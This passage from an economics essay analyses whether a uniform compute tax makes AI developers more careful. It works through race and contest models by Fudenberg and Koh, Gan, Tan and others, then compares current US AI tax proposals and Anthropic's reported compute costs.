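In the simplest case, the monthly hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold. Suppose a month of top-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 4 per cent and lowers its rival's by 2 per cent, and the threshold rises at half the top speed. A firm that stays on the threshold for a month gives up half a month of top-speed progress.

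If its rival races regardless, a firm that holds back loses 2 per cent of its future profits but avoids a month of hazard. Racing is therefore an equilibrium only if the hazard is at most 2 per cent a month. If both firms hold back, each loses 2 per cent through its own restraint and regains 1 per cent through its rival's, so pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least 1 per cent a month.

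If the tax cuts top speed by a fifth, a month on the threshold loses only 0.3 months of progress, measured at the old top speed, because racing would have gained less in that time. The two limits fall to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent.

| Monthly hazard above the threshold | Equilibria before the tax | Equilibria after the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 per cent | Racing only | Racing only |
| 0.8 per cent | Racing only | Racing and pacing |
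| 1.5 per cent | Racing and pacing | Pacing only |

In this model, a uniform tax can make developers more careful because it reduces what they give up by holding back, while the danger they avoid by doing so stays the same. In the middle row, the tax only makes pacing possible, since two firms that expect each other to race will still race.

The discount rate doesn't affect these limits because the hazard is constant. If the hazard rose as firms got further above the threshold, the discount rate would matter, since impatient firms care less about the high hazards they would reach later. Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress and a higher hazard can each favour pacing but never racing, while a higher discount rate does the opposite. A lower top speed raises all three relative to the speed of development, so it has opposing effects on the choice between pacing and racing.

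Fudenberg and Koh compare the effects in a numerical example where the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, which again moves at half of top speed. They summarise the rising hazard by the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable. Dividing that constant hazard by the difference between top speed and the threshold's speed gives an index of how strongly firms are pushed towards restraint. In this example, pacing is an equilibrium if the index is at least 1, and racing is an equilibrium if it is at most 2.

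| Raised by a factor of 1.25, relative to development | Index |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| Safety progress | 1.95 |
| Safety progress and hazard | 2.29 |
| Safety progress, hazard and discounting | 1.97 |

The first two changes alone would have ruled out racing, but discounting cancels about two-thirds of their effect, so racing remains barely possible. If top speed falls to 0.75 of its old level instead of 0.8, the index reaches 2.03 and only pacing is possible.

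In the same example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival catches up, although the rival will race throughout. Before the tax, slowing down would reduce the leader's expected profits by 1.5 per cent compared with racing. If the tax lowers top speed to 0.8, slowing down would reduce them by only 0.2 per cent, and at 0.75 it would raise them by 0.2 per cent. Two firms that race from the threshold also earn about 4 per cent more at a top speed of 0.8 than before the tax, so they would have reason to welcome it.

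When the hazard rises in proportion to distance above the threshold, discounting is never the dominant effect at either limit. A lower top speed can therefore make pacing possible or rule out racing, but it can't rule out pacing or make racing possible, whatever the other numbers are. If the tax brings top speed below the threshold's speed, firms that start on the threshold can't get above it, and the danger disappears.

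These results depend on safety progress not slowing under the tax. If the threshold represents alignment research that runs on the same taxed chips, that research may also slow by a fifth. The index in the example then rises only from 1.80 to 1.83, and the tax is close to neutral.

A tax may also make secret racing less rewarding. In one version of the model, rivals see a firm's internal progress only after a fixed lag, so a firm that breaks away from pacing can build up a lead before anyone responds. The tax slows the firm's progress but doesn't lengthen the lag, which is set in calendar time, so the secret lead shrinks. With a six-month lag and a threshold that moves at half of top speed, the lead falls from 3 months of progress at the pre-tax top speed to 1.8 months.

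### A contest over arrival dates

Gan's model initially looks more favourable to neutrality. In it, three labs go through a takeoff period, which starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and customers get the rest. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

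The odds depend only on the differences between arrival dates, so a tax that delayed evenly matched labs equally would not change the odds. If the labs were unequal, the tax would lengthen the leader's advantage, as in the earlier races to a finish line, but only slightly here. A lab that puts half its compute into research arrives after 18 months, and one that puts in a quarter arrives after 22.1. If both had a fifth less compute and kept the same research shares, the 4.1-month gap between them would grow by about four days.

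The labs' choice of speed depends on what Gan calls the value of a month, V. This is how much one more month of delay for all labs would reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the takeoff period. If V is 1 per cent, an extra month reduces cumulative hazard by 0.01.

Suppose the three labs are level and one of them considers arriving slightly earlier. Per month saved, the gains and losses are as follows.

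- It collects its payoff sooner, which is worth 0.25 per cent at the model's discount rate.
- Its chance of winning rises by about 1.67 percentage points. The prize is worth 1.5 times what each lab expects to receive in total, so this adds 2.5 per cent to its payoff.
- It adds to the danger, but it runs only one of the three frontier systems, so cumulative hazard rises by V/3.

The lab stops speeding up when V/3 equals 2.75 per cent, or when V is about 8.3 per cent a month. For any number of labs N, the condition is

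V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the odds to a month's lead, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The calibration has N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Gan picked κ so that racing labs would put half of their compute into research, so the 8.3 per cent is not an estimate from data. Labs acting together would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25 per cent.

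### Cutting every lab's compute by a fifth

The labs in this model don't buy compute. Their stock grows at a fixed rate whatever they do, so a tax has to be modelled as a smaller stock. If each lab's budget is fixed, a 25 per cent tax leaves it with 80 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had at every date.

If the labs keep 50 per cent of this smaller stock in research, the takeoff period lengthens from 18 months to about 19.3. The delay is small because research speed grows only with the square root of research compute, so losing a fifth of the compute reduces speed by about 11 per cent. Compute also keeps growing, so the labs reach each later stage with more of it.

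But the labs would not stay at 50 per cent. On the slower path, V is only about 7.8 per cent a month. The right-hand side of the condition does not depend on compute, so it is still 8.3 per cent, and each lab gains by speeding up.

We can calculate how much the labs speed up using a substitution like the one in the simple model. With the safety share fixed, a lab's research share affects its payoff only through the amount of compute the lab puts into research. A lab that put 50 of its 100 units into research can still put in 50 when it has only 80 left, by raising its research share from 50 to 62.5 per cent. If all three labs do this, they return to the original equilibrium, finishing in 18 months with no delay and the same 75 per cent probability of catastrophe.

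In this model, the tax leaves the danger unchanged because it does not delay the race. Customers absorb the entire cut that would otherwise fall on research compute, and the compute supplied to them falls by 42 per cent. Under the neutrality argument, the tax also leaves the danger unchanged, but it does delay the race.

The following table compares this response with two others. In each case, a lab has 100 units of compute before the tax and 80 after it, and 5 per cent goes to safety.

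| Response to the tax | Research compute | Customers' compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 45 | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Keep the same shares | 40 | 36 | 19.3 months | About 72 per cent |
| Protect research | 50 | 26 | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| Protect customers | 31 | 45 | 20.8 months | About 69 per cent |

The labs in the model choose to protect research because their payoffs don't count customer revenue, a limitation that Gan acknowledges. They therefore lose nothing by taking chips away from paying customers. A real lab would lose income that it might need to pay for its compute.

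Figures on how labs use their compute suggest that full offset would take a lot of compute away from paying customers. In the companion paper on compute allocation, Gan cites Anthropic's registration statement, which says that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If a lab had 100 units of compute, used 27 of them for paying customers, and then lost 20 while protecting every other use, it would have 7 left for those customers. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, fungible pool", so it could presumably shift much of it, but it is much less clear that it would want to give up about three-quarters of the compute that brings in revenue.

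Labs differ in how much compute they could shift from customers to research to make up for the tax. A lab that already devotes a larger share of its compute spending to research has less left to shift. Gan collects estimates that research and development made up about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, and about 60 per cent of Anthropic's in 2025.

Full offset also relies on the assumption in Gan's model that the speed of safety learning depends on the share of compute used for safety research, not the amount. The tax reduces safety compute from 5 units to 4, but the share is still 5 per cent, so the labs learn as quickly as before.

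In the calibration, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If the same formula applied to the amount of safety compute instead, the tax would slow learning by about 5 per cent. Labs that had restored their research to 50 units would still finish in 18 months, but they would know less about safety by then, and the probability of catastrophe would rise slightly, to about 77 per cent.

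Even when customers don't matter, labs can offset only part of a large tax, because safety takes 5 per cent of their compute and research can't go above 95 per cent. A lab reaches that ceiling when it has lost about 47 per cent of its compute, which would take a 90 per cent tax on a fixed budget. A larger tax causes some delay. With a 150 per cent tax, labs would have 40 units left, and the takeoff period would last about 19.6 months if they all stayed at the ceiling. Customers would get nothing at that point, so the model no longer believably describes companies that sell AI services.

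If a tax does cause delay, its effect on risk depends on what happens during the extra time. At the racing speed in Gan's calibration, each extra month reduces cumulative hazard by 10.8 per cent through gains in safety knowledge, but adds 2.6 per cent through longer exposure to systems already in use. The net reduction is the 8.3 per cent given above, apart from rounding. Delay could instead increase total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that once some risky technology exists, faster development can lower total risk, because it brings protective technology sooner and makes society richer and more willing to pay for safety.

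### When to deploy

Developers in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, choose only when to deploy. The first to deploy pays an investment cost and, if its system is safe, collects the system's value. A disaster would cost both developers the same amount whichever of them caused it, so it drops out when a developer compares leading with following. If the loser gets nothing, a developer deploys as soon as

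value × chance that the system is safe = investment cost.

A uniform 25 per cent rise in the investment cost raises the value needed for deployment by 25 per cent at any given level of safety. This applies only to costs that a developer can still avoid by not deploying. A tax on past training runs would not affect the decision, because the developer has already paid for them whether it leads or follows.

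In Tan's model, safety rises with research time, so developers that deploy later release safer systems. Suppose the system's value starts at 10 and grows at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, the investment cost is 10, and the chance that the system is safe after τ years is 1 − e^(−0.1τ). The table shows the effects of a higher investment cost and of slower progress separately.

| | Years until deployment | Chance that the system is safe |
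|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4.8 | 38 per cent |
| Investment cost 25 per cent higher | 5.5 | 42 per cent |
| Value grows a fifth more slowly | 5.4 | 42 per cent |
| Value and safety learning both a fifth slower | 6.0 | 38 per cent |

The higher cost makes deployment later and safer. Slower growth in value does the same, as long as safety research continues at the same calendar pace. But if safety learning slows by the same fraction as value growth, developers deploy 25 per cent later and are as likely to cause a disaster as before. Only the timing changes in this model because the deployment condition contains no discount rate or monthly hazard that would also have to slow.

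## When the tax changes the prize or the number of developers

In the simple model, a safe winner collects 120 at any tax rate, and the tax never changes who takes part. A real tax could lower the prize, because a winner that pays more for compute may build a less capable system and earn less from selling it. It could also lead some developers to leave the race and, less obviously, others to join.

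In the model, the safety share is 1/(2 − q), where q is a developer's chance of winning. It doesn't depend on the prize, V, so the assumption of a fixed prize matters less for safety than it seems to.

### Prizes that grow with capability

A more capable system would presumably earn its owner more. If the prize grows as the square root of the winner's performance, four times the performance earns twice as much. A developer that loses 1 per cent of its performance then loses half a per cent of the prize as well as (1 − q) per cent of its chance of winning. It therefore gives up more by taking precautions, and its best safety share falls to 1/(2.5 − q). For two identical developers, that share is one half, compared with two-thirds when the prize is fixed.

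A 25 per cent tax now has a larger effect on capability. Developers buy less, which lowers the prize, so they buy less still. Their capability falls by 36 per cent and their spending by 20 per cent, but the safety share stays at one half. At any scale, losing 1 per cent of performance costs a developer half a per cent of the prize, so the trade-off between safety and performance is the same in the smaller race.

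| How the prize grows with the winner's performance | Safety share, with or without the tax | Fall in capability | Fall in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 67 per cent | 20 per cent | None |
| As the fourth root | 57 per cent | 26 per cent | 7 per cent |
| As the square root | 50 per cent | 36 per cent | 20 per cent |

The tax now cuts developers' expected profits by 7 per cent in the fourth-root case, whereas with a fixed prize they lose nothing. In the square-root case, the two developers only break even with or without the tax, so any fixed cost of taking part would drive one of them out.

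If the prize is not a simple power of performance, the tax can change the safety share slightly. For example, half of a prize of 120 might be fixed, perhaps as a government contract, while the other half grows as the square root of performance. The tax shrinks only the second half, so a smaller fraction of the prize depends on performance, and the safety share rises from 57.1 to 57.8 per cent. The safety share falls instead if customers will not pay for a system below some minimum quality. As the tax pushes developers closer to that minimum, they lose a larger fraction of the prize with each 1 per cent of performance, so they give up less performance for safety.

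Chung (1994), in *Rent-Seeking Contest When the Prize Increases With Aggregate Efforts*, studied a contest in which the prize grows with the contestants' total effort. Each contestant's effort helps its rivals by enlarging the prize but harms them by lowering their odds of winning. Total effort could therefore be too low or too high, and Chung finds that it is too high.

The prize in an AI race might grow with the developers' combined performance if they learned from each other's published research. In the simple model, suppose the prize grows as the square root of the two developers' combined performance. Each developer's safety share is then 57 per cent, and at that share they buy 2.25 times as much capability as would maximise their joint profit. A 50 per cent tax would remove the excess and make the developers and the government better off in total. It would not change the safety share,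 so a tax could be well worth having on economic grounds without making developers any more careful.

### The prize compared with the loss

The size of the prize does affect safety if a failure costs the winner something besides the prize. A developer whose system caused a disaster might face legal claims or lose its existing business. Call this loss D. Winning is then worth sV − (1 − s)D on average, and a small increase in safety is worth more than before because it makes the prize more likely and the loss less likely. For two identical developers, the best safety share becomes

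s = 2/3 + D/(3(V + D)).

With a prize of 120 and a loss of 60, each developer gives up 77.8 per cent of its capability for safety. If the tax lowers the prize to 96 and leaves the loss at 60, that share rises to 79.5 per cent.

| What a disaster costs, besides the prize | Safety share, prize of 120 | Safety share, prize of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.7 per cent | 66.7 per cent |
| The winner loses 60 | 77.8 per cent | 79.5 per cent |
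| Every developer loses 60 | 75.0 per cent | 76.5 per cent |
| The winner loses half the value of the prize | 77.8 per cent | 77.8 per cent |

Neutrality therefore requires a fixed ratio of the prize to the loss, not a fixed prize. In the last row, the tax reduces the prize and the loss by a fifth each, so the ratio stays the same.

A compute tax can lower the prize by covering the compute that serves customers. Gan points out that research and customer services draw on the same chips, so a tax on all compute would also raise the winner's costs after the race. If the winner expects 216 of revenue and 96 of compute costs, its prize is 120. A 25 per cent tax adds 24 to the costs and cuts the prize to 96. The winner could raise its prices or serve fewer customers, but it would do so only if that left it with more than 96. The prize therefore ends up between 96 and 120, and the safety share rises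 by at most 1.7 percentage points.

The tax could also reduce the loss more than the prize. A developer's loss in a disaster includes its existing business, and a tax due to expire before the race ends would lower the value of that business but not the prize. If D fell from 60 to 48 while the prize stayed at 120, the safety share would fall from 77.8 to 76.2 per cent, because a developer with less to lose takes more risk.

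### What the losers get

In the race where chance assigns capability, teams may also benefit when a rival wins safely, and the gap between the payoffs of winning and losing determines how hard they compete. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses this model to analyse a proposed commitment by developers to donate much of any extremely large profit to good causes. The clause multiplies the payoffs of winner and losers by a common factor, which does not change anyone's safety choice. It also narrows the gap between those payoffs, which makes the race safer, just as lower enmity would.

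The same reasoning applies to a tax that lowers the prize. If enmity is 0.5, a safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0.5 to a loser. A tax that reduced only the winner's payoff, to 0.8, would affect behaviour in the same way as reducing enmity to 0.375. With two teams, m = 1 and public information, the disaster probability would fall from 41.7 to 32.8 per cent. But if the tax made AI services more expensive for everyone, and so also cut the losers' payoff by a fifth, the probability would not change. It would also stay the same if losers got nothing to begin with, because the tax would then only rescale the payoffs.

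How the government spends the revenue could also matter. If it taxed the prize itself and spent the money on things that every developer valued, the losers would share in the win, much as they do under the clause. For example, suppose enmity is 1 and the winner gives up half the prize for purposes that all teams value at 80 per cent of what the money would be worth to them as winners. The disaster probability in the same two-team race then falls from 66.7 to 45.3 per cent. A compute tax is less effective at this than a tax on the prize, because losers have to pay it too.

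### A smaller prize in the contest over arrival dates

The prize has a larger effect in Gan's race, where labs choose how fast to go. Each of the three labs keeps some value as long as no catastrophe occurs, whoever wins, and the contested prize is worth three times that amount. The labs stop speeding up at a value of about 8.3 per cent for a month, which Gan calls the racing hurdle.

If a tax cuts the contested prize by a fifth and leaves the rest of each lab's value unchanged, the formula's hurdle falls from 8.3 per cent to about 7.4 per cent. The hurdle stays at 8.3 per cent if everything a lab owns loses a fifth of its value, and rises to 9.1 per cent if only the uncontested part does. As in the simple model, a smaller prize makes developers more careful only if they have other things to lose and those things keep their value.

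| Contested prize, as a multiple of a lab's other value | Racing hurdle, per month | Share of compute in research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.0 per cent | 95 per cent (the maximum) | 81 per cent |
| 3 (Gan's baseline) | 8.3 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 2.4 (a fifth lower) | 7.4 per cent | About 33 per cent | About 70 per cent |
| 1 | 4.5 per cent | 8 per cent | 49 per cent |
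| 0 | 0.75 per cent | 0.33 per cent | 12 per cent |

The row for a prize a fifth lower is an interpolation from Gan's results. It implies a takeoff period of about 20 months instead of 18. In the same model, a tax that only took away a fifth of each lab's compute would cause no delay.

How much the prize matters depends on how dangerous the race is. Only a powerful contest could make labs put half their compute into research despite a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. When Gan fits the model to a probability of 25 per cent instead, the racing hurdle is only 1.7 per cent, and a larger share of it comes from discounting and from each lab's neglect of the risk it imposes on others. Cutting the prize by a fifth then lowers the hurdle to about 1.6 per cent.

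### Who can afford to race

Developers have some costs that don't depend on how much capability they buy, such as a minimum research team or a first data centre. In the simple model with n identical developers and a prize V, each expects a profit of V/(n(2n − 1)) before paying these fixed costs. A uniform percentage tax on capability does not change that profit, but it may raise the fixed costs.

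| Developers in the race | Expected profit of each before fixed costs, prize of 120 | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 67 per cent |
| 3 | 8 | 60 per cent |
| 4 | 4.3 | 57 per cent |
| 5 | 2.7 | 56 per cent |

If the fixed cost is 7, three developers take part and each expects a profit of 1. A fourth would lose money. A 25 per cent tax that also applies to the fixed cost raises it to 8.75. Three developers can no longer all break even, so one leaves. The remaining two raise their safety shares from 60 to 67 per cent, and the disaster probability falls from 40 to 33 per cent. The race takes 20 per cent longer, rather than the 25 per cent longer it would have taken if all three had stayed, because each remaining developer has a better chance of winning and spends more.

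A smaller prize can have the same result. If the fixed cost stays at 7 and the prize falls from 120 to 96, each of three developers expects only 6.4 before fixed costs, so again one leaves. The prize doesn't directly affect the safety share in this model, but it helps determine how many developers race, which does affect the share. The tax is neutral only if the ratio of fixed costs to the prize stays constant or changes too little to drive anyone out.

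The number of developers falls in steps as the tax rises. With a fixed cost of 7, a 14 per cent tax leaves all three developers in the race, and a 15 per cent tax removes one. The tax would have to reach 186 per cent to remove another. If the fixed cost were 6, a 25 per cent tax would raise it to 7.5 and nobody would leave. The effect also depends on how much of the fixed cost is compute. If 3 of the 7 went on chips and the rest on salaries, the 25 per cent tax would raise the total to 7.75, which three developers could still afford.

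A developer that has already built its first data centre cannot recover the money by leaving, so a new tax would drive it out only if it still had large fixed costs to pay. The tax would be more likely to discourage newcomers, who have not yet built one. The number of developers would then stay the same, when without the tax it would have grown.

The surviving developers' expected profit after fixed costs rises from 1 to 11.25. Even if all three developers were equally likely to be the one that left, each would expect a profit of 7.5, so all three would favour the tax. In practice the weakest developer would probably leave first, and a large company that knew this could support a compute tax for reasons unrelated to safety. In this model the tax improves safety by limiting competition, so a critic could fairly call it a barrier to competition.

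### Fewer labs in Gan's model

Gan also finds that more competitors make each lab race harder. Each lab then has more rivals whose share of the prize it can take. It also accounts for a smaller fraction of the total hazard, and so ignores more of the danger it creates.

| Labs | Racing hurdle, per month | Share of compute in research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
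| 2 | 5.0 per cent | 11 per cent | 27.7 months | 53 per cent |
| 3 | 8.3 per cent | 50 per cent | 18 months | 75 per cent |
| 4 | 10.6 per cent | 95 per cent | 14.6 months | 81 per cent |

In Gan's model, if a tax drove out one of three labs, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 22 percentage points, compared with 7 in the simple model. The effect is larger partly because labs in Gan's model can slow down a great deal when competition weakens.

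These figures are based on the assumption that the total hazard depends on how fast the labs go but not on how many there are. When a lab leaves, each of the other two becomes responsible for half of the hazard instead of a third. That could be right if the departing lab's customers and researchers moved to its rivals, which then ran larger and riskier operations. But the lab's exit could also remove one dangerous system and leave each remaining system as dangerous as before.

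Gan's formula for this second case gives a hurdle of 7.5 per cent for two labs. They would slow down much less, cutting research to about 34 per cent of their compute. The probability of catastrophe would still fall to about 55 per cent, because there would be a third fewer systems. The two assumptions give almost the same risk for different reasons, which makes it more believable that going from three labs to two would help.

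They give different answers for going from four labs to three. If each lab brings its own hazard, the hurdle rises from 8.0 to 8.3 per cent when the fourth lab leaves, so the others race slightly harder. This is because with four labs, the contested prize is smaller relative to the combined value of everything else the labs own, which outweighs the extra rivalry. The total risk still falls, from about 83 to 75 per cent, because there is one fewer system. A regulator that watched only the remaining labs' speed would wrongly think the exit had raised the total risk.

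A lab can reduce the competition its rivals face without leaving the industry. In one of Gan's calculations, one of three labs cuts its research almost to zero. The other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. But a smaller cut may not slow the rivals. When one of three level labs holds back slightly, the others slow down only if the contested prize is more than three times a lab's other value. In the baseline it is exactly three times, so they do not react. If a tax had already reduced the prize by a fifth, they would speed up a little.

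If some developers leave the race, the tax's effect on the remaining developers could also change. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, cutting resources is helpful when the number of firms is above a critical level and harmful when it is below. If a tax pushed the industry below that level, any further cut would be harmful.

### When higher costs bring developers in

A uniform tax can also increase the number of competitors. Ritz (2008), in *Influencing Rent-Seeking Contests*, finds that uniformly raising contestants' effort costs can increase total effort. When contestants are unequal, the policy reduces the stronger ones' advantage, and weaker ones that would otherwise have stayed out enter.

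Contest theorists often regard this kind of levelling as desirable, since large differences in ability can lead to low effort. Golf handicaps and the extra weight that favourites carry in horse races both make contests closer. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) explains that most contest models have an organiser who wants as much total effort as possible. A government that taxes compute to slow an AI race wants less effort, so Ritz's result would be bad news for it.

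In a ratio contest, the tax has this levelling effect only if it adds the same amount, not the same percentage, to everyone's unit costs. For example, suppose three developers have unit costs of 1, 2 and 3.2, with a prize of 120 and no safety choice. The third stays out, and the other two buy 40 units of capability between them. A tax of 0.5 per unit brings the third in, because its cost is now proportionally closer to its rivals', and it wins about 4 per cent of the time.

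But total capability still falls, to 31 units. In a ratio contest with constant unit costs, it always falls when every developer's cost rises. If X is total capability, a developer with unit cost c wins with probability 1 − cX/V, or stays out if that is negative. These probabilities must add up to 1, so X has to fall when every c rises. The newcomer enters because the others have cut back, and it replaces only a little of what they cut.

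A tax can raise total effort if entering the race has a fixed cost. Suppose the only potential entrants are the developers with unit costs of 1 and 2, and each must decide whether to pay a fixed cost of 15 before buying any capability. Without the tax, the weaker developer's expected profit before the fixed cost is 13.3, so it stays out. The stronger one then has no rival and can win with a tiny purchase. A tax of 0.5 per unit, with the fixed cost untaxed, raises the weaker developer's expected profit before the fixed cost to 16.9. It therefore enters, and the two developers buy 30 units in total, up from almost none.

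That example exaggerates the change, because a real developer without rivals would still need a capable system to have anything worth selling. But entry can also make an existing race more dangerous, even when total capability falls. In a version of the model that includes the safety choice again, two developers pay 1 per unit of capability and a third pays 2. Each developer that takes part also pays 1 in salaries, which are not taxed.

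| | No tax | Tax of 1 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the race | 2 | 3 |
| Total capability | 40 | 21.5 |
| Safety share of the two stronger developers | 67 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Safety share of the third | – | 55 per cent |
| Disaster probability | 33 per cent | 38 per cent |

Without the tax, the third developer expects to earn only about 0.2 before its fixed cost, so it stays out. With the tax, it expects about 2 and enters. The stronger developers respond to their lower odds of winning by cutting precautions, and the newcomer, which has the worst odds, is the least careful of the three. The tax nearly halves the capability that developers buy but still raises the probability of disaster. It also reduces each stronger developer's expected profit before fixed costs from 20 to 13, so these two would oppose it, whereas the survivors of a tax that drove a competitor out would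 have welcomed it.

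## How far a real compute tax fits the assumptions

In most of the models so far, the tax covers all the compute developers use in the race. Most of the AI taxes that American politicians and economists proposed in 2025 and 2026 would work differently, because their main purpose is to raise money.

### Current proposals

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, and others on revenue, data and tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes). The aims in its summary include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on nearby communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and limiting corporate power. These aims do not include slowing the race or making developers more careful.

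A bill in the House of Representatives would charge major AI companies 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their AI revenue, whichever is greater. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would create jobs in fields such as construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Ron Wyden wants a new excise tax on data centres and an end to some of their tax breaks (Becker, 2026, *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers*). Senator Elizabeth Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data-centre electricity, apparently the first in the country, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*.

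A few proposals are closer to the tax in the models. *Taxing AI to serve public good* (O'Neil, 2025) suggests taxing energy, chips or compute time. The blog Bayesian Investor argues for a temporary tax on AI hardware to raise emergency revenue in case AI replaces many workers at once, and treats slower robot adoption as a minor bonus.

It is hard to design one tax that both slows AI and raises a lot of money. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* explains that a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks the activity it taxes, so a tax that raises a lot of money probably isn't slowing AI much.

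Two detailed plans for slowing the frontier would use rules to set how developers split their compute, a choice that a uniform tax leaves to them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies might have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would move compute out of capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

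### Objections, and a tax that favours safety

The think tank ITIF makes four arguments against the tax in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. The tax would hold back productivity growth, which forecasters expect to be only 1.4 per cent a year until 2035. It would push investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide. It would do little to protect government revenue, because labour's share of income would have to fall by five percentage points in a single year before revenue declined. And it would address mass unemployment, which AI is unlikely to cause because at most about 8 per cent of jobs are at high risk of automation.

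Some economists object to taxing compute because it is an input to other production. Albrecht argues in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the tax would discourage the investment that makes AI cheaper. In *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) distinguish productive capital from final AI services. In a passage that Reason Foundation quotes, they compare a tax on computing resources to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

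Someone who wants the tax for safety could accept lost productivity in exchange for delay. ITIF's point about investment abroad is more of a problem for neutrality, because a national tax doesn't reach foreign rivals. In the simple model, if developer A's unit costs are half of B's and only A pays a 25 per cent tax, A's chance of winning falls from 63 to 59 per cent and the probability of disaster rises from 31.4 to 32.4 per cent.

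ITIF probably overstates how easily a moderate tax would shift the race abroad. Bayesian Investor points out that data centres take years to move. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If the tax cut American compute by a fifth and left China's unchanged, the United States would still have about seven times as much.

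Eyal-Cohen and Arbel also start from international competition, but they conclude that the government should use taxes to favour safety. They estimate that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. They argue that rules forcing labs to bear the risks are largely unavailable because people see them as holding back only American firms. Their proposed tax credit would make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. They would also give consumers incentives to buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Their earlier draft, which TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* summarises, included escalating penalties for developers that did not comply.

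Such a credit could make the race safer even where a uniform tax has no effect. In that case, under Jensen and colleagues' square-root model, a 25 per cent discount on safety compute would raise a developer's chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 82 per cent if the developer's spending did not change.

The credit also has practical problems. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A credit against that tax would be worth nothing to them until they owed it, unless the government paid the credit in cash, while a profitable rival such as Alphabet could use it immediately. Developers might also label capability work as safety work to claim the credit. Lifland and colleagues face the same problem with their proposed minimum share of compute for safety, and would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results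 from that compute. A credit could carry the same condition.

### Compute's share of costs

Even a tax with a single rate can raise developers' costs unequally. If compute is 60 per cent of one developer's costs and 40 per cent of another's, a 25 per cent tax raises their costs by 15 and 10 per cent before they adjust. If each can then replace just enough compute with staff to keep compute's share of its costs constant, the increases shrink to 14.3 and 9.3 per cent, but the gap stays almost the same.

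In the simple model, this inequality makes little difference to safety.

| Developer with the larger compute share | Disaster probability, no tax | Disaster probability, 25 per cent tax |
|---|---|---|
| One of two developers with equal unit costs | 33.3 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| The leader, whose unit costs are half its rival's | 31.4 per cent | 31.7 per cent |
| The laggard, whose unit costs are twice its rival's | 31.4 per cent | 31.2 per cent |

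Anthropic's registration statement for its stock sale provides some of the best recent figures on compute's share of an AI developer's costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. Operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which compute and infrastructure made up 53 per cent. A year earlier, revenue was $1.163 billion and compute cost $2.334 billion. Parekh's *AI* (2026) gives an operating loss of $2.1 billion for that earlier period, so compute's share was then about 72 per cent.

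A 25 per cent tax would have raised Anthropic's costs by about 18 per cent in the first half of 2025 and 13 per cent in the first half of 2026, if the tax had not changed how much compute it used. That drop over one year is about as large as the difference between the two invented developers. Parekh reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026. The tax would have cost about $1.4 billion that quarter, turning the profit into a loss.

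Other developers also spend heavily on compute. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* reports that Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, each spend more on compute than on everything else combined. The frontier labs at Google and Meta are harder to compare because they share chips with the rest of their companies.

None of these figures separates electricity from the rest of compute. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that outside partners will secure the power for the data centres Anthropic is planning and Anthropic will lease the compute, so it will presumably pay for electricity through its rent. A tax on electricity alone would have a much smaller effect than a tax on compute. If electricity were a tenth of the cost of compute, for example, a 25 per cent electricity tax would raise the cost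 of compute by 2.5 per cent and Anthropic's total costs by about 1.3 per cent.

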